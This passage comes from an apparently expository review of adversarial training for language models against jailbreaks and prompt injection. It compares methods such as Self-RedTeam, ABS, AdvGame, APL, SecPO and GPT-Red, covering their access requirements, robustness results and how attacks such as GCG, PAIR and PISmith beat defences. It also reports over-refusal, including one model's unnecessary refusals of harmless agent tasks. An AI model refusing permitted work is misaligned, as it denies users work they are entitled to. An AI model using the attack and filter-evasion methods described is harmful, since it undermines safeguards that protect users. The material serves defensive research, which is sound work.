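$$\eta\,\big(-\lVert g_D\rVert^2+g_A\cdot g_D\big)$$

The term $-\lVert g_D\rVert^2$ is the attacker's loss from facing a better defender, and a separate attacker would have the same loss. Only $g_A\cdot g_D$ comes from sharing weights. It is negative if the two roles pull the weights in opposing directions, and positive if they pull in similar directions, in which case training the defender also helps the attacker. If the two directions were random, they would be almost exactly perpendicular in a space of 7 billion weights, with a cosine of around 1/84,000, and the effect would be negligible. They aren't random,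 because both roles deal with the same requests, but La Malfa and colleagues infer that they conflict without measuring the angle between them.

Some of the effects attributed to using one model for both roles would also occur with two separate models. When the defender resists an attack, training makes that attack less likely. This has been interpreted as the model learning to avoid prompts it can already handle, but a separate attacker should also abandon attacks that fail.

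The analysis also sets the attacker's policy equal to the defender's, leaving out the role instructions "without loss of generality". The instructions matter because a policy depends on everything in the model's input, so the same weights give different policies under different instructions. A large enough network could learn to write strong attacks under one instruction and safe replies under the other. Sharing weights makes it harder to improve one policy without affecting the other, and a smaller network probably has less capacity to keep them separate.

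### Separate adapters on a shared base

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the base model and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each role. Updating the defender's adapter can't change the attacker's weights, so $g_A\cdot g_D$ disappears from the formula. ABS keeps Self-RedTeam's instructions, judge and main rewards. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest version of ABS adds about 250 million weights, or 1.8%.

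To compare the attackers, La Malfa and colleagues gave each one 100 harmful requests to disguise, sent the disguised requests to the same untrained Qwen model, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether its answers gave substantial harmful help.

| Attacks on the original Qwen model (ASR) | Self-RedTeam attacker | ABS attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 18% | 35% |
| 7 billion parameters | 9% | 24% |

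These gaps are probably too large to be chance, but 100 prompts leave a lot of uncertainty. At 7 billion parameters, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 to 25 percentage points. All the verdicts also come from a single AI judge.

Some of ABS's advantage at 3 billion parameters comes from basic competence. According to GPT-5.4's review of the transcripts, the Self-RedTeam attacker at that size often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack. At 7 billion parameters it usually wrote a coherent attack, but it was too short or too thinly disguised. ABS attacks at 7 billion parameters averaged 251 tokens, compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam. At 14 billion parameters the lengths were close, at 136 tokens for ABS and 122 for Self-RedTeam.

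La Malfa and colleagues also tested each method's attacker against the other method's defender. ABS attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 18% at 7 billion, while Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded against ABS defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. The researchers conclude that the Self-RedTeam defender is "markedly more permissive", but the gap may partly reflect the attackers, because ABS attackers were also stronger against the original model. A fair comparison of the defenders would test both against the same attacker.

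Their fixed benchmarks do provide that, since every defender faces the same prompts:

| Qwen model and benchmark (ASR) | Original | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 3B, DAN | 67.7% | 60.3% | 32.0% |
| 3B, HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 7B, DAN | 61.3% | 42.3% | 38.3% |
| 7B, HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
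| 14B, WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| 14B, DAN | 64.7% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| 14B, HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

ABS is clearly better at 3 billion parameters, and the two methods are about level at 7 billion. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam is safer on five of the study's seven safety measures, though one of those leads is tiny. A larger network may be able to keep the two roles apart without separate weights, which would explain this pattern. But La Malfa and colleagues say that adapters on larger models need careful tuning, which could also explain it.

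The 3-billion-parameter result also depends on the choice of adapter. The table shows the best of four versions, a rank-32 adapter trained for 100 steps. A rank-16 adapter trained for the same number of steps scored 86.7% on WildJailbreak (lower is better), barely better than Self-RedTeam's 88.5%.

Separate adapters don't guarantee stable training either. A rank-32 adapter on the 7-billion-parameter model was working normally after 50 steps but had collapsed after 100. Every WildJailbreak attack then succeeded, and compliance was only 3.2% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. La Malfa and colleagues say a typical collapse produces strings of exclamation marks.

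ABS preserved reasoning ability better at the smallest model size. Average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% under Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% under ABS. At 14 billion parameters, neither method caused a loss on average. The ABS scores at that size match the original model's on all five tests to the last reported digit, which is odd enough to justify checking whether the test loaded the adapter.

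The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. On XSTest, the original 7-billion-parameter model complied with 91.2% of harmless questions and Self-RedTeam with 88.8%. La Malfa and colleagues give the ABS figure as 88.4% in their main results and 91.5% in a later breakdown, which they present as an improvement on the original model. The higher figure matches ABS's refusal score on XSTest's harmful questions, so it may come from the wrong column.

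Self-RedTeam also does worse in this study than in other teams' tests:

| Qwen 7B on WildJailbreak, tested by | Original (ASR) | Self-RedTeam (ASR) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | 43% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | 41% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 19% |

The teams used different judges and test settings, and possibly different versions of the trained model, so their absolute rates needn't match. But La Malfa and colleagues measured less than half the reduction that the other two teams found, so their comparison may understate how well the shared model works.

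ABS and Self-RedTeam differ in how many weights they adjust, as well as in what the two roles share. Self-RedTeam adjusts every weight in the model, while ABS adjusts a small fraction of them. Adjusting fewer weights could itself protect reasoning ability or alter the attacks. Training one shared adapter for both roles would separate this effect from the effect of sharing.

### Two separate models

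AdvGame goes further and shares no weights between its players. Paulus and colleagues argue that sharing weights can mix up the two objectives, make attacks less varied, or make the attacker refuse to attack. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender.

"Necessarily" seems too strong, since a model could help write a jailbreak under one instruction and resist it under another. But the concern does apply to a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads it can give it the attacker's instruction. With separate models or adapters, the developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

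Separate models also let each player start from the version of Llama that suits its role, as in AdvGame. A shared model must start both roles from the same version. Liu and colleagues tried Self-RedTeam with a standard Llama and an uncensored one. Training the uncensored model cut its attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 99.1% to 24.0%, close to the 21.4% reached from the standard model. But compliance with harmless prompts fell to 80.6%, compared with 93.6%.

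Paulus and colleagues compared the finished defenders on usefulness as well as safety. They used ArenaHard and AlpacaEval to measure general helpfulness, and IFBench to measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Measure | Qwen original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |
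| IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless compliance | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| XSTest, harmless compliance | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |

AdvGame does better on most of the usefulness measures, especially on Llama, but it has no such lead on over-refusal. Self-RedTeam refuses slightly fewer harmless prompts on Qwen, and on Llama each method does better on one of the two tests. AdvGame is usually much safer, but Self-RedTeam resisted DAN better on Llama, with an attack success rate of 32.3% compared with 42.0%.

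The Llama comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues used the Qwen model that Liu and colleagues released, but had to train the Llama version themselves. The AlpacaEval score of that Llama version fell by more than half. Liu and colleagues report a smaller drop, from 24.7 to 21.4 with their full method and to 17.7 without the everyday examples. The run by Paulus and colleagues looks more like training without those examples, or with poorly chosen settings.

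Even the Qwen comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing one model, because AdvGame also has a different attacker reward, a much larger judge, side-by-side comparisons and averaged models. The GRPO version of AdvGame drops the last two and is the closest match to Self-RedTeam. On Qwen, it scored 51.5 on ArenaHard, compared with 52.2 for Self-RedTeam. Its attack success rate was 14.9% on HarmBench, compared with 16.8%, and 31.7% on DAN, compared with 36.3%. It kept the large lead described earlier only on WildJailbreak. Most of AdvGame's advantage on the other three tests therefore seems to come from how it scores and updates the models rather than from keeping them separate.

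## What access to the model does the training need, and who has it?

All the researchers discussed so far could change the weights of the models they were defending. A company that rents a model usually can't, which may be what Cai and colleagues mean by their objection about black-box settings. But the training has to both find inputs that make the defender misbehave and change the defender so that those inputs stop working. Many methods can find these inputs just by sending the defender text and reading its replies, while changing the defender always requires some way to update its weights.

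### What the attacker gets to see

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) distinguishes black-box access from *grey-box access*. A grey-box attacker also sees the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs, or can approximate them.

The attacker in that study uses prompt injection to make an agent send out private data. The attacker doesn't know what the private data is or exactly what the user will ask, so it tests each injection on $N$ invented cases. It then tries to minimise one of two losses, depending on its access:

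$$L_{\text{black}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{attack fails in case } i],\qquad L_{\text{grey}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

The black-box loss is just the share of failures. In the grey-box loss, $p_i$ is the probability that the injection succeeds in case $i$.

The difference between black-box and grey-box access matters most when attacks rarely work. Suppose one injection succeeds 0.1% of the time and another 1%. If a black-box attacker tries each 20 times, the weaker one has a 98% chance of failing every time and the stronger one has an 82% chance, so the attacker will probably see no difference between them. A grey-box attacker can see immediately that one is ten times as likely to work, and can start improving it.

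### Why queries can't replace gradients

Some methods need more than probabilities. Gradient search and embedding-space training, both described earlier, need gradients. Latent-space training also needs access to the activations inside the network, because it shifts them, often at several layers.

An attacker without the weights could in theory estimate a gradient from queries. For each number $e_i$ in the input embeddings, it would raise the number slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the losses:

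$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}\approx\frac{L(e+h\,u_i)-L(e-h\,u_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $u_i$ is the direction that changes only $e_i$. This is a *central difference*, and it takes two queries per number. If the attacker controls 20 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, one gradient has 81,920 numbers and takes 163,840 queries. Anyone with the weights can compute the same gradient with one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as much arithmetic as two queries.

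Ten such steps on each of SecPO's 19,157 training examples would require about 31 billion queries. SecPO's text search used about 4.6 million.

The attacker could save queries by measuring the slope along random directions instead of testing every number. But in a space with 81,920 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 1/286. An estimate with a cosine of 0.5 to the gradient would take about 20,500 random directions and two queries for each, or roughly 41,000 queries per step.

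Even these calculations overstate what an attacker can do. Public interfaces generally accept text and convert it to embeddings on the provider's side, so a customer cannot submit a slightly shifted embedding. Methods that depend on gradients or activations require white-box access.

### Scoring attacks by probability

Adversarial Preference Learning (APL) requires only grey-box access to find attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, start with a public dataset in which each prompt has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The attacker rewrites a prompt in eight ways, and APL gives each rewrite $x'$ the score

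$$R(x')=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{def}}(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{def}}(y_w\mid x')}-\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x')}$$

The first term is high when the rewrite makes the defender favour the rejected answer. The second term subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the same quantity, computed for the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The attacker then trains with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring rewrite over its lowest-scoring one. The defender trains with DPO to prefer $y_w$ over $y_l$ when given the highest-scoring rewrite.

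This removes two of the larger costs described earlier. The method has no judge, and the defender doesn't write an answer to each attack. It only reads the two stored answers. Each experiment took about eight hours, on at least two A100 GPUs for Mistral-7B and four for Llama 3 8B. (The A100 is an older model than the H200.)

But the score covers only two answers. If a rewrite leads the defender to give a different harmful answer, the score may not reflect it. The published algorithm also has no separate check that a rewrite keeps the original meaning, so the stored answers may no longer fit the new prompt.

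The choice of $\alpha$ matters because the defender starts as a copy of the reference model. With $\alpha=1$, the two terms cancel and every attack scores zero, so the attacker has nothing to learn from until the defender changes. After that, the attacker scores highest on prompts where training has made the defender worse. It scores little on faults that the model had from the start, although those are the faults that training should remove.

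$\alpha=1$ did worst in the tests. GPT-4o judged the trained defender's answer less harmful than the original model's 65.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for $\alpha=0.2$. But there were only 60 prompts, and the win rate was 71.7% at both $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.4$. That is only seven fewer wins than at $\alpha=0.2$, so the peak there could easily be luck.

Other results support the method better. On Mistral, the success rate of plain harmful requests from HarmBench fell from 56.3% to 11.3%. It fell only to 31.3% when the attacker stayed fixed, and to 22.5% when a separate reward model scored the attacks. Llama had less room to improve. Its rate fell from 7.5% to 6.3%, and training against a fixed attacker worked equally well.

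The effect on over-refusal is unclear. Wang and colleagues report that Mistral's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 20.0% to 40.9%, and they describe the test as 250 harmless prompts. But they may have used the full XSTest, which has 450 prompts, 200 of them harmful. The second rate, given as 40.89%, doesn't match any whole number of prompts out of 250, but 184 out of 450 rounds to it. Of the study's twelve refusal rates, eleven fit a total of 450 and only two fit 250. If the study did use the full set, a perfect model would refuse 44.4% of the prompts, and some or all of the apparent increase in over-refusal could be correct refusals of harmful prompts.

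### Comparing the requirements

The table compares what each method needs to find attacks and turn them into training data. All seven also need a way to update the defender's weights.

| Method | Needed from the defender | Work per example | Attacker model | Judge | Labels or stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Gradients for tokens | Often hundreds of steps | None | None | Target answer |
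| Embedding-space training | Gradients at the input | About 5 to 10 steps | None | None | Good and bad answers |
| Latent-space training | Activations and their gradients | Several steps | None | None | Good and bad answers |
| APL | Probabilities of stored answers | 8 rewrites | Trained alongside the defender | None | Good and bad answers |
| Self-RedTeam | Text | One answer per attack | The defender itself | Yes | Harmful and harmless seeds |
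| AdvGame | Text | Up to 4 answers | Trained alongside the defender | Yes | Harmful and harmless seeds |
| SecPO | Text | 240 answers | Rented | Yes | Trusted and untrusted text |

The three methods at the bottom can find attacks with black-box access. If Cai and colleagues mean that synchronous methods generally need gradients to find attacks, their claim is wrong for these three.

Black-box methods have other requirements that can be just as hard to meet, such as an attacker model that will write attacks. Chen and colleagues trained SecPO with a rented Gemini model as the attacker, but they report that recent Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mercury models refuse to help write injections. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still help.

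Chen and colleagues see these refusals as an opportunity because developers could reserve the strongest attacker models for authorised defenders, who could then train against better attacks than criminals can produce. This would help only while the models that generate attacks without refusing remain clearly weaker. Independent researchers would also need a developer's permission to run this kind of training.

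SecPO also requires text to be labeled as trusted or untrusted. It puts untrusted data in a separate type of message, and the software that assembles the model's input prevents text in that message from being marked as a user's instruction. An application can usually label a web page or an incoming email correctly. But if a user copies a paragraph from a website into their own request, the application may label it as trusted unless the user has a way to mark it as untrusted. Chen and colleagues exclude cases where the labels are missing.

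### Who has which access

| | Text replies | Token probabilities | Gradients and activations | Ability to change weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company using an online service | Yes | Sometimes, in part | No | Only through a fine-tuning service |
| User of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Outside auditor | Yes | By agreement | By agreement | Rarely |

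Partial access to token probabilities may not be enough for APL. Services that provide these probabilities often give them only for the tokens the model wrote and a few likely alternatives. APL needs the probability of every token in an answer chosen in advance, including a harmful answer that the model might be very unlikely to write.

An outside auditor can use black-box methods to find attacks and pass them to the developer, who then updates the model. This completes the training loop without giving the auditor access to the weights. But if each exchange takes days or weeks, the process is closer to staged rounds than to synchronous training.

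Users of open-weight models can run any of the methods, but whether that protects anyone depends on the threat. Someone who wants harmful help from an open model doesn't need a jailbreak, since they can download a version without its safety training, like the Llama attacker that Paulus and colleagues used. Training against jailbreaks therefore matters mainly when the model runs on computers the attacker doesn't control.

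Prompt injection is different because the person running the model is the victim and wants the defence to work. A company that runs its own open-weight agent can benefit from training it against injections. But attackers can download the same model and practise on it with white-box access, unless the company keeps its trained version private.

### Could a fine-tuning service be enough?

Some providers let customers train a rented model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy on them but keeps the weights. The customer could then attack this copy, upload the successful attacks with better answers, and repeat.

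Training would be slow for a customer following SecPO's schedule, who would have to submit about 75 training jobs, one for each update. If each job took half an hour to queue and finish, the jobs alone would take about 38 hours. The customer would also pay for every reply the defender gave during the search.

The loss function is another obstacle, because a standard DPO service gives the model in training and the reference model the same prompt, whereas SecPO needs the reference model to read the clean document. The customer could instead pair each injected document with the original model's answer to the clean version and use ordinary supervised training. This would still teach the defender to ignore the injection, but without the direct comparison with the bad answer.

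Training against jailbreaks could be harder to arrange, because a provider may reject training files full of harmful requests. A customer who solved all these problems would still have to repeat the training whenever the provider retired the underlying model.

Other services give customers more control over open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, launched in 2025, lets a customer sample from a model and then calculate and apply each update. This is much closer to what a synchronous method needs, and the customer doesn't have to own the hardware. But Tinker does not help a company whose product depends on a closed model.

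### What a product adds to the model

Even a developer with full access usually trains a simpler system than the product people attack. The product may add a hidden system prompt, filters on inputs and outputs, outside tools, limits on how often users can send requests, and monitoring for suspicious behaviour. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tests the model without such protections and assumes that attackers have unlimited attempts.

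Some of these additions make a real attack harder than the one in training. When a product refuses a request, an outsider may not know whether the model or a filter blocked it, and so learns less about how to improve the attack. Rate limits also restrict the search for a working attack. In Chen and colleagues' agent tests, the successful attacks on their best-defended model took a median of 96 attempts. Blocking an attacker after 95 attempts would have stopped at least half of them, provided the attacker couldn't open another account or practise elsewhere. Only seven attacks succeeded, so this is weak evidence about typical attacks.

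Adding a system prompt or tools to a model can create weaknesses that training on the bare model won't expose. The prompt may contain an instruction that conflicts with the model's safety training, and a tool may turn a bad answer into a bad action. The best remedy is to train with the same prompts and tools that the product will use, but a model developer can't do this for every company that builds on its model.

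When a company uses a model through an online service, the provider may also update the model without notice. A filter that the company tuned to the old model's faults may then miss the new one's. Repeating the attack tests regularly would reveal some of the missed faults, but only after users have been exposed to them.

### What developers do with full access

OpenAI holds the weights of its own models, but its main automated attacker uses grey-box access. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a varied group of defenders that train at the same time. Most of its work concerns prompt injection, and a training episode goes roughly as follows:

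1. The program chooses a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place to insert the attack, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tests it on the defender. It can often see the defender's full response and the token probabilities, and it uses them to revise the attack.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version, and automatic checks give it a reward of zero if it changed anything that a real attacker couldn't reach.
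4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.

GPT-Red can make only a limited number of test queries, but they still give it an advantage over making independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches using another attacker, an internal model they had not trained for this task. With the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it could build on the defender's earlier responses, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

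OpenAI could have used gradient attacks instead of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues regard the two as complementary, but note that gradient attacks often require white-box access and many queries, and transfer poorly to new models and settings. So even developers who have the weights have reason to use black-box or grey-box methods to find readable attacks on agents.

GPT-Red is also the largest example of synchronous adversarial training in the literature discussed here. It used computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. They report that training remained stable and that the attacker changed its strategy as the defenders improved. This is evidence that such training isn't always unstable, but it comes from the developer, and outsiders can't easily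 repeat a run of that size.

The self-play run produces the attacker, which OpenAI then uses to write adversarial prompts while training a production model. It has done this with increasingly strong attackers for every production model since GPT-5.2, including GPT-5.6. Even if its weights stay fixed at this stage, the attacker can adapt to the new model by testing attacks on it before submitting them.

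Google DeepMind's approach in 2025 was closer to staged rounds. Its researchers ran automated attacks to find weaknesses in Gemini 2.0, then used the results to train Gemini 2.5. In one of the attacks, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements based on the estimated probability that the target will obey. The researchers report that adversarial training made the model harder to attack without a noticeable loss of ability. They also say it isn't enough on its own, because nobody can list every possible attack, and they recommend further protections around the model.

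Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as another developer that uses reinforcement learning for adversarial training. They say it rewards models for resisting attacks that come from human testers, other prompted models, or real attempts against products. Wallace and colleagues argue that these sets of attacks are too small, so models overfit to their patterns. OpenAI built GPT-Red partly to avoid this problem.

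Full access doesn't guarantee a good balance between security and usefulness. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in AgentDyn, a test of AI agents, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They attribute much of the shortfall to unnecessary refusals. AgentDyn has only 60 such tasks, so the gap is eight tasks. The models also differ in many ways besides their safety training.

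### What a company without the weights can do

One option for a company that can't update its rented model is to switch to an open model that somebody else has already trained. For example, Chen and colleagues released a version of their defended 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that runs on one desktop graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Switching solves the access problem, but the company may lose abilities that only a larger closed model has.

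It could also limit what the agent can do. For example, an agent that summarises email doesn't need permission to send any. This works even if the model follows an injected instruction, but it isn't an option when the user's task requires the action the attacker wants.

Adversarial training is still possible if the company trains something other than the main model. *AEGIS* (2025), which Chen and colleagues discuss as related work, improves a defensive prompt against adaptive injections. The prompt takes the defender's place in the training loop and the model's weights don't change, so text access to the model is enough. But a prompt can only steer abilities the model already has, and it may stop working after a model update.

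Another possibility is a *guard model*, a separate classifier that reads the inputs, the outputs or both and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. The company owns the guard's weights, so it can train the guard as the defender. *DuoGuard* (2025) does this in a two-player game, with a generator that writes difficult examples and a classifier that learns from them. Wallace and colleagues point out that DuoGuard's defender is only a classifier, not a general language model. Because the defender is a separate classifier, a company can use the method without access to the main model's weights.

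A guard can block a harmful answer but, unlike the defender in AdvGame, can't replace it with a helpful redirection. It can also block many harmless requests even when its error rate looks low. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a guard that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones out of 100,000. About 92% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

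The guard's errors may also overlap with the main model's. If each fails on 10% of attacks and the errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But a disguised request that gets past one language model may well get past another, and an attacker can look for prompts that beat both. The company could train the guard against such prompts by rewarding its own attacker model only when a prompt passes the guard and draws a harmful answer from the rented model. This needs no access to the rented model's weights, but it needs a great many queries, and the provider may treat them as abuse and close the account.

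## Does the trained model resist attackers it did not train against?

Even a developer with full access to a model can't choose who attacks it after release. In published tests, training against one attacker protects the defender against other attackers that write in ordinary language. The protection is less reliable against kinds of attack that the training attacker never produced, and it may not extend at all to misbehaviour that isn't seen during training.

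### What the training attacker can reach

As with images, the min-max objective promises a low loss only on inputs that the attacker can produce. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of those prompts, the defender's worst case over all prompts is the larger of two numbers:

$$\max_{x}L(\theta,x)=\max\Big\{\max_{x\in\mathcal{A}}L(\theta,x),\ \max_{x\notin\mathcal{A}}L(\theta,x)\Big\}$$

Training lowers the first number. It lowers the second only if the defender happens to generalise, which the objective doesn't require.

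When the attacker is a language model, $\mathcal{A}$ has no sharp boundary, because the attacker gives every string some probability. But the KL penalty limits how far the attacker can move from its starting model. For the best attacker under a penalty of strength $\beta$, no prompt is more than $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was at the start, where $\Delta R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A kind of prompt that the starting model writes once in a billion attempts would then appear at most about once in 45,000. An AdvGame run produces at most 64,000 attacks, so the defender would train on such a prompt once or twice, if at all.

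Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that, for image classifiers, only methods that optimise attacks during training have given meaningful robustness, and only within the space of attacks used in training.

### Static and adaptive tests

A *static attack* stays the same whatever the defender does, while an *adaptive attack* is tailored to a particular defender. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt injection on four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One version uses Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that applies DPO to simple fixed injections.

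| Training | Static (ASR) | Genetic (ASR) | TAP (ASR) | PISmith (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Live attacks, DPO loss | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Live attacks, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

The static test tries six fixed templates on each example. Genetic and TAP are searches that test up to 800 injections per example and use the results to choose what to try next. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defender, then gives it ten attempts per example.

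Meta-SecAlign looks almost perfect on the static test but almost useless on the other three. The static test also ranks two of the defences in the wrong order. Meta-SecAlign scores slightly better on it than the version trained with DPO on live attacks, although that version is far more secure against every adaptive attack.

The last two rows help separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the new loss. Adversarial training accounts for 73% to 81% of the improvement across the three attacks when measured in percentage points. The two contribute about equally when measured as ratios, because adversarial training divides the rate by 2.7 to 4.0 and the new loss divides what remains by 2.4 to 3.4. Neither measure shows how much the loss would achieve alone, since Chen and colleagues don't report how SecPO without adversarial training does against these three attacks.

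SecPO trained the defender against a fourth method, PAIR, so all three test attacks were new to it. But PAIR, Genetic and TAP all use a language model to revise injections based on earlier results, so two of the tests come from the same broad class as the training attack. PISmith is a better test of transfer to a different class, and the defender did best against it. However, PISmith had 80 times fewer attempts per example, so its lower success rate doesn't show that it is a weaker method.

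Some evidence suggests that resistance transfers well beyond the training attacks. Chen and colleagues' Qwen model, trained on the stored Llama attacks, resisted every attempt to plant instructions in images, although its defensive training used only text. Meta-SecAlign failed in 77% to 100% of the same tests.

In two sets of agent tests, 147 injections still worked against the Qwen model. Chen and colleagues found that these often presented the unwanted action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of the 140 successful injections on one benchmark, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might notice nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that future attackers could plant false information without any instruction. Training a model to ignore instructions in data would not obviously help it resist such attacks.

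### Stronger attacks and human attackers

Defences other than Meta-SecAlign have also failed. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. They succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases against the three defences that had trained on attacks prepared beforehand.

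Another of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, is closer to synchronous training because it tunes a detector with a min-max objective. Its developers had reported that it caught almost all attacks, including gradient attacks. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to switch the protected model from the user's task to a different one. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Training against an attacker therefore isn't enough if that attacker tries too narrow a range of attacks.

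Attackers also succeed more often when they know how the defence works. Against a detector called MELON, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no such knowledge and 95% of the time with full details. The attacks in Chen and colleagues' tests adapt to the defender's responses, but nobody redesigned them to exploit SecPO's particular weaknesses, so a determined attacker might succeed more than 12% of the time.

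Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. Pooling the efforts of hundreds of people slightly favours the human side of this comparison, but the result shows that a defence can survive an automated search and still have weaknesses that people can find. Neither the SecPO study nor the AdvGame study reports testing its defenders against human attackers.

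### Readable attacks and token strings

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame against jailbreak methods it had not trained on. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts, while GCG uses gradients to find token strings that usually look like gibberish. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B against these methods and against AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten tries per request.

| Attack | Original (ASR) | Self-RedTeam (ASR) | AdvGame (ASR) |
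|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame resists PAIR and TAP about as well as it resists the attacker it trained with, which is good evidence that its resistance generalises across attacks written in readable text. However, Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP with default settings. Nasr and colleagues criticise this practice because a generic attack with a modest budget may miss weaknesses that a tuned one would find.

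Self-RedTeam barely improved on readable attacks, but it did about as well as AdvGame against GCG's token strings. What AdvGame learned about readable disguises evidently gave it no extra protection against GCG. The rates fit a test set of 320 requests, so the gap between the two methods would be only six requests and could easily be chance. Llama shows the same pattern, with GCG succeeding 24.4% of the time against AdvGame and 25.3% against Self-RedTeam.

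One version of AdvGame, trained with GRPO on Llama, did resist token-string attacks well. GCG succeeded against it only 9.4% of the time, though its heavy over-refusal may explain the result.

Readable attacks can also differ from those the training attacker writes. On DAN, a fixed set of jailbreaks shared online, AdvGame reduced the attack success rate against Llama only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Against the same defender, the adaptive attacks PAIR and TAP succeeded 9.1% and 12.8% of the time. So a static test can be harder than an adaptive one if it contains a style that neither the training attacker nor the test attacker tends to write. A real attacker can pick whichever method works best, so the highest success rate across tests is a better guide to security than the average.

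### Would a filter catch the token strings?

Paulus and colleagues left token strings out of training on purpose. Keeping to readable text makes the search easier, and they argue that developers can stop other attacks with a *perplexity* filter. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text looks to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $x_i$ given the tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random-looking strings can have a perplexity in the thousands, so a filter can block anything above a threshold.

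The argument is plausible for attackers who don't know about the filter. A filter would need to catch only about 72% of the successful strings to bring GCG's 25.3% down to PAIR's 7.2%. GCG also requires the defender's weights and a lot of compute. According to Nasr and colleagues, its usual settings are 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short string.

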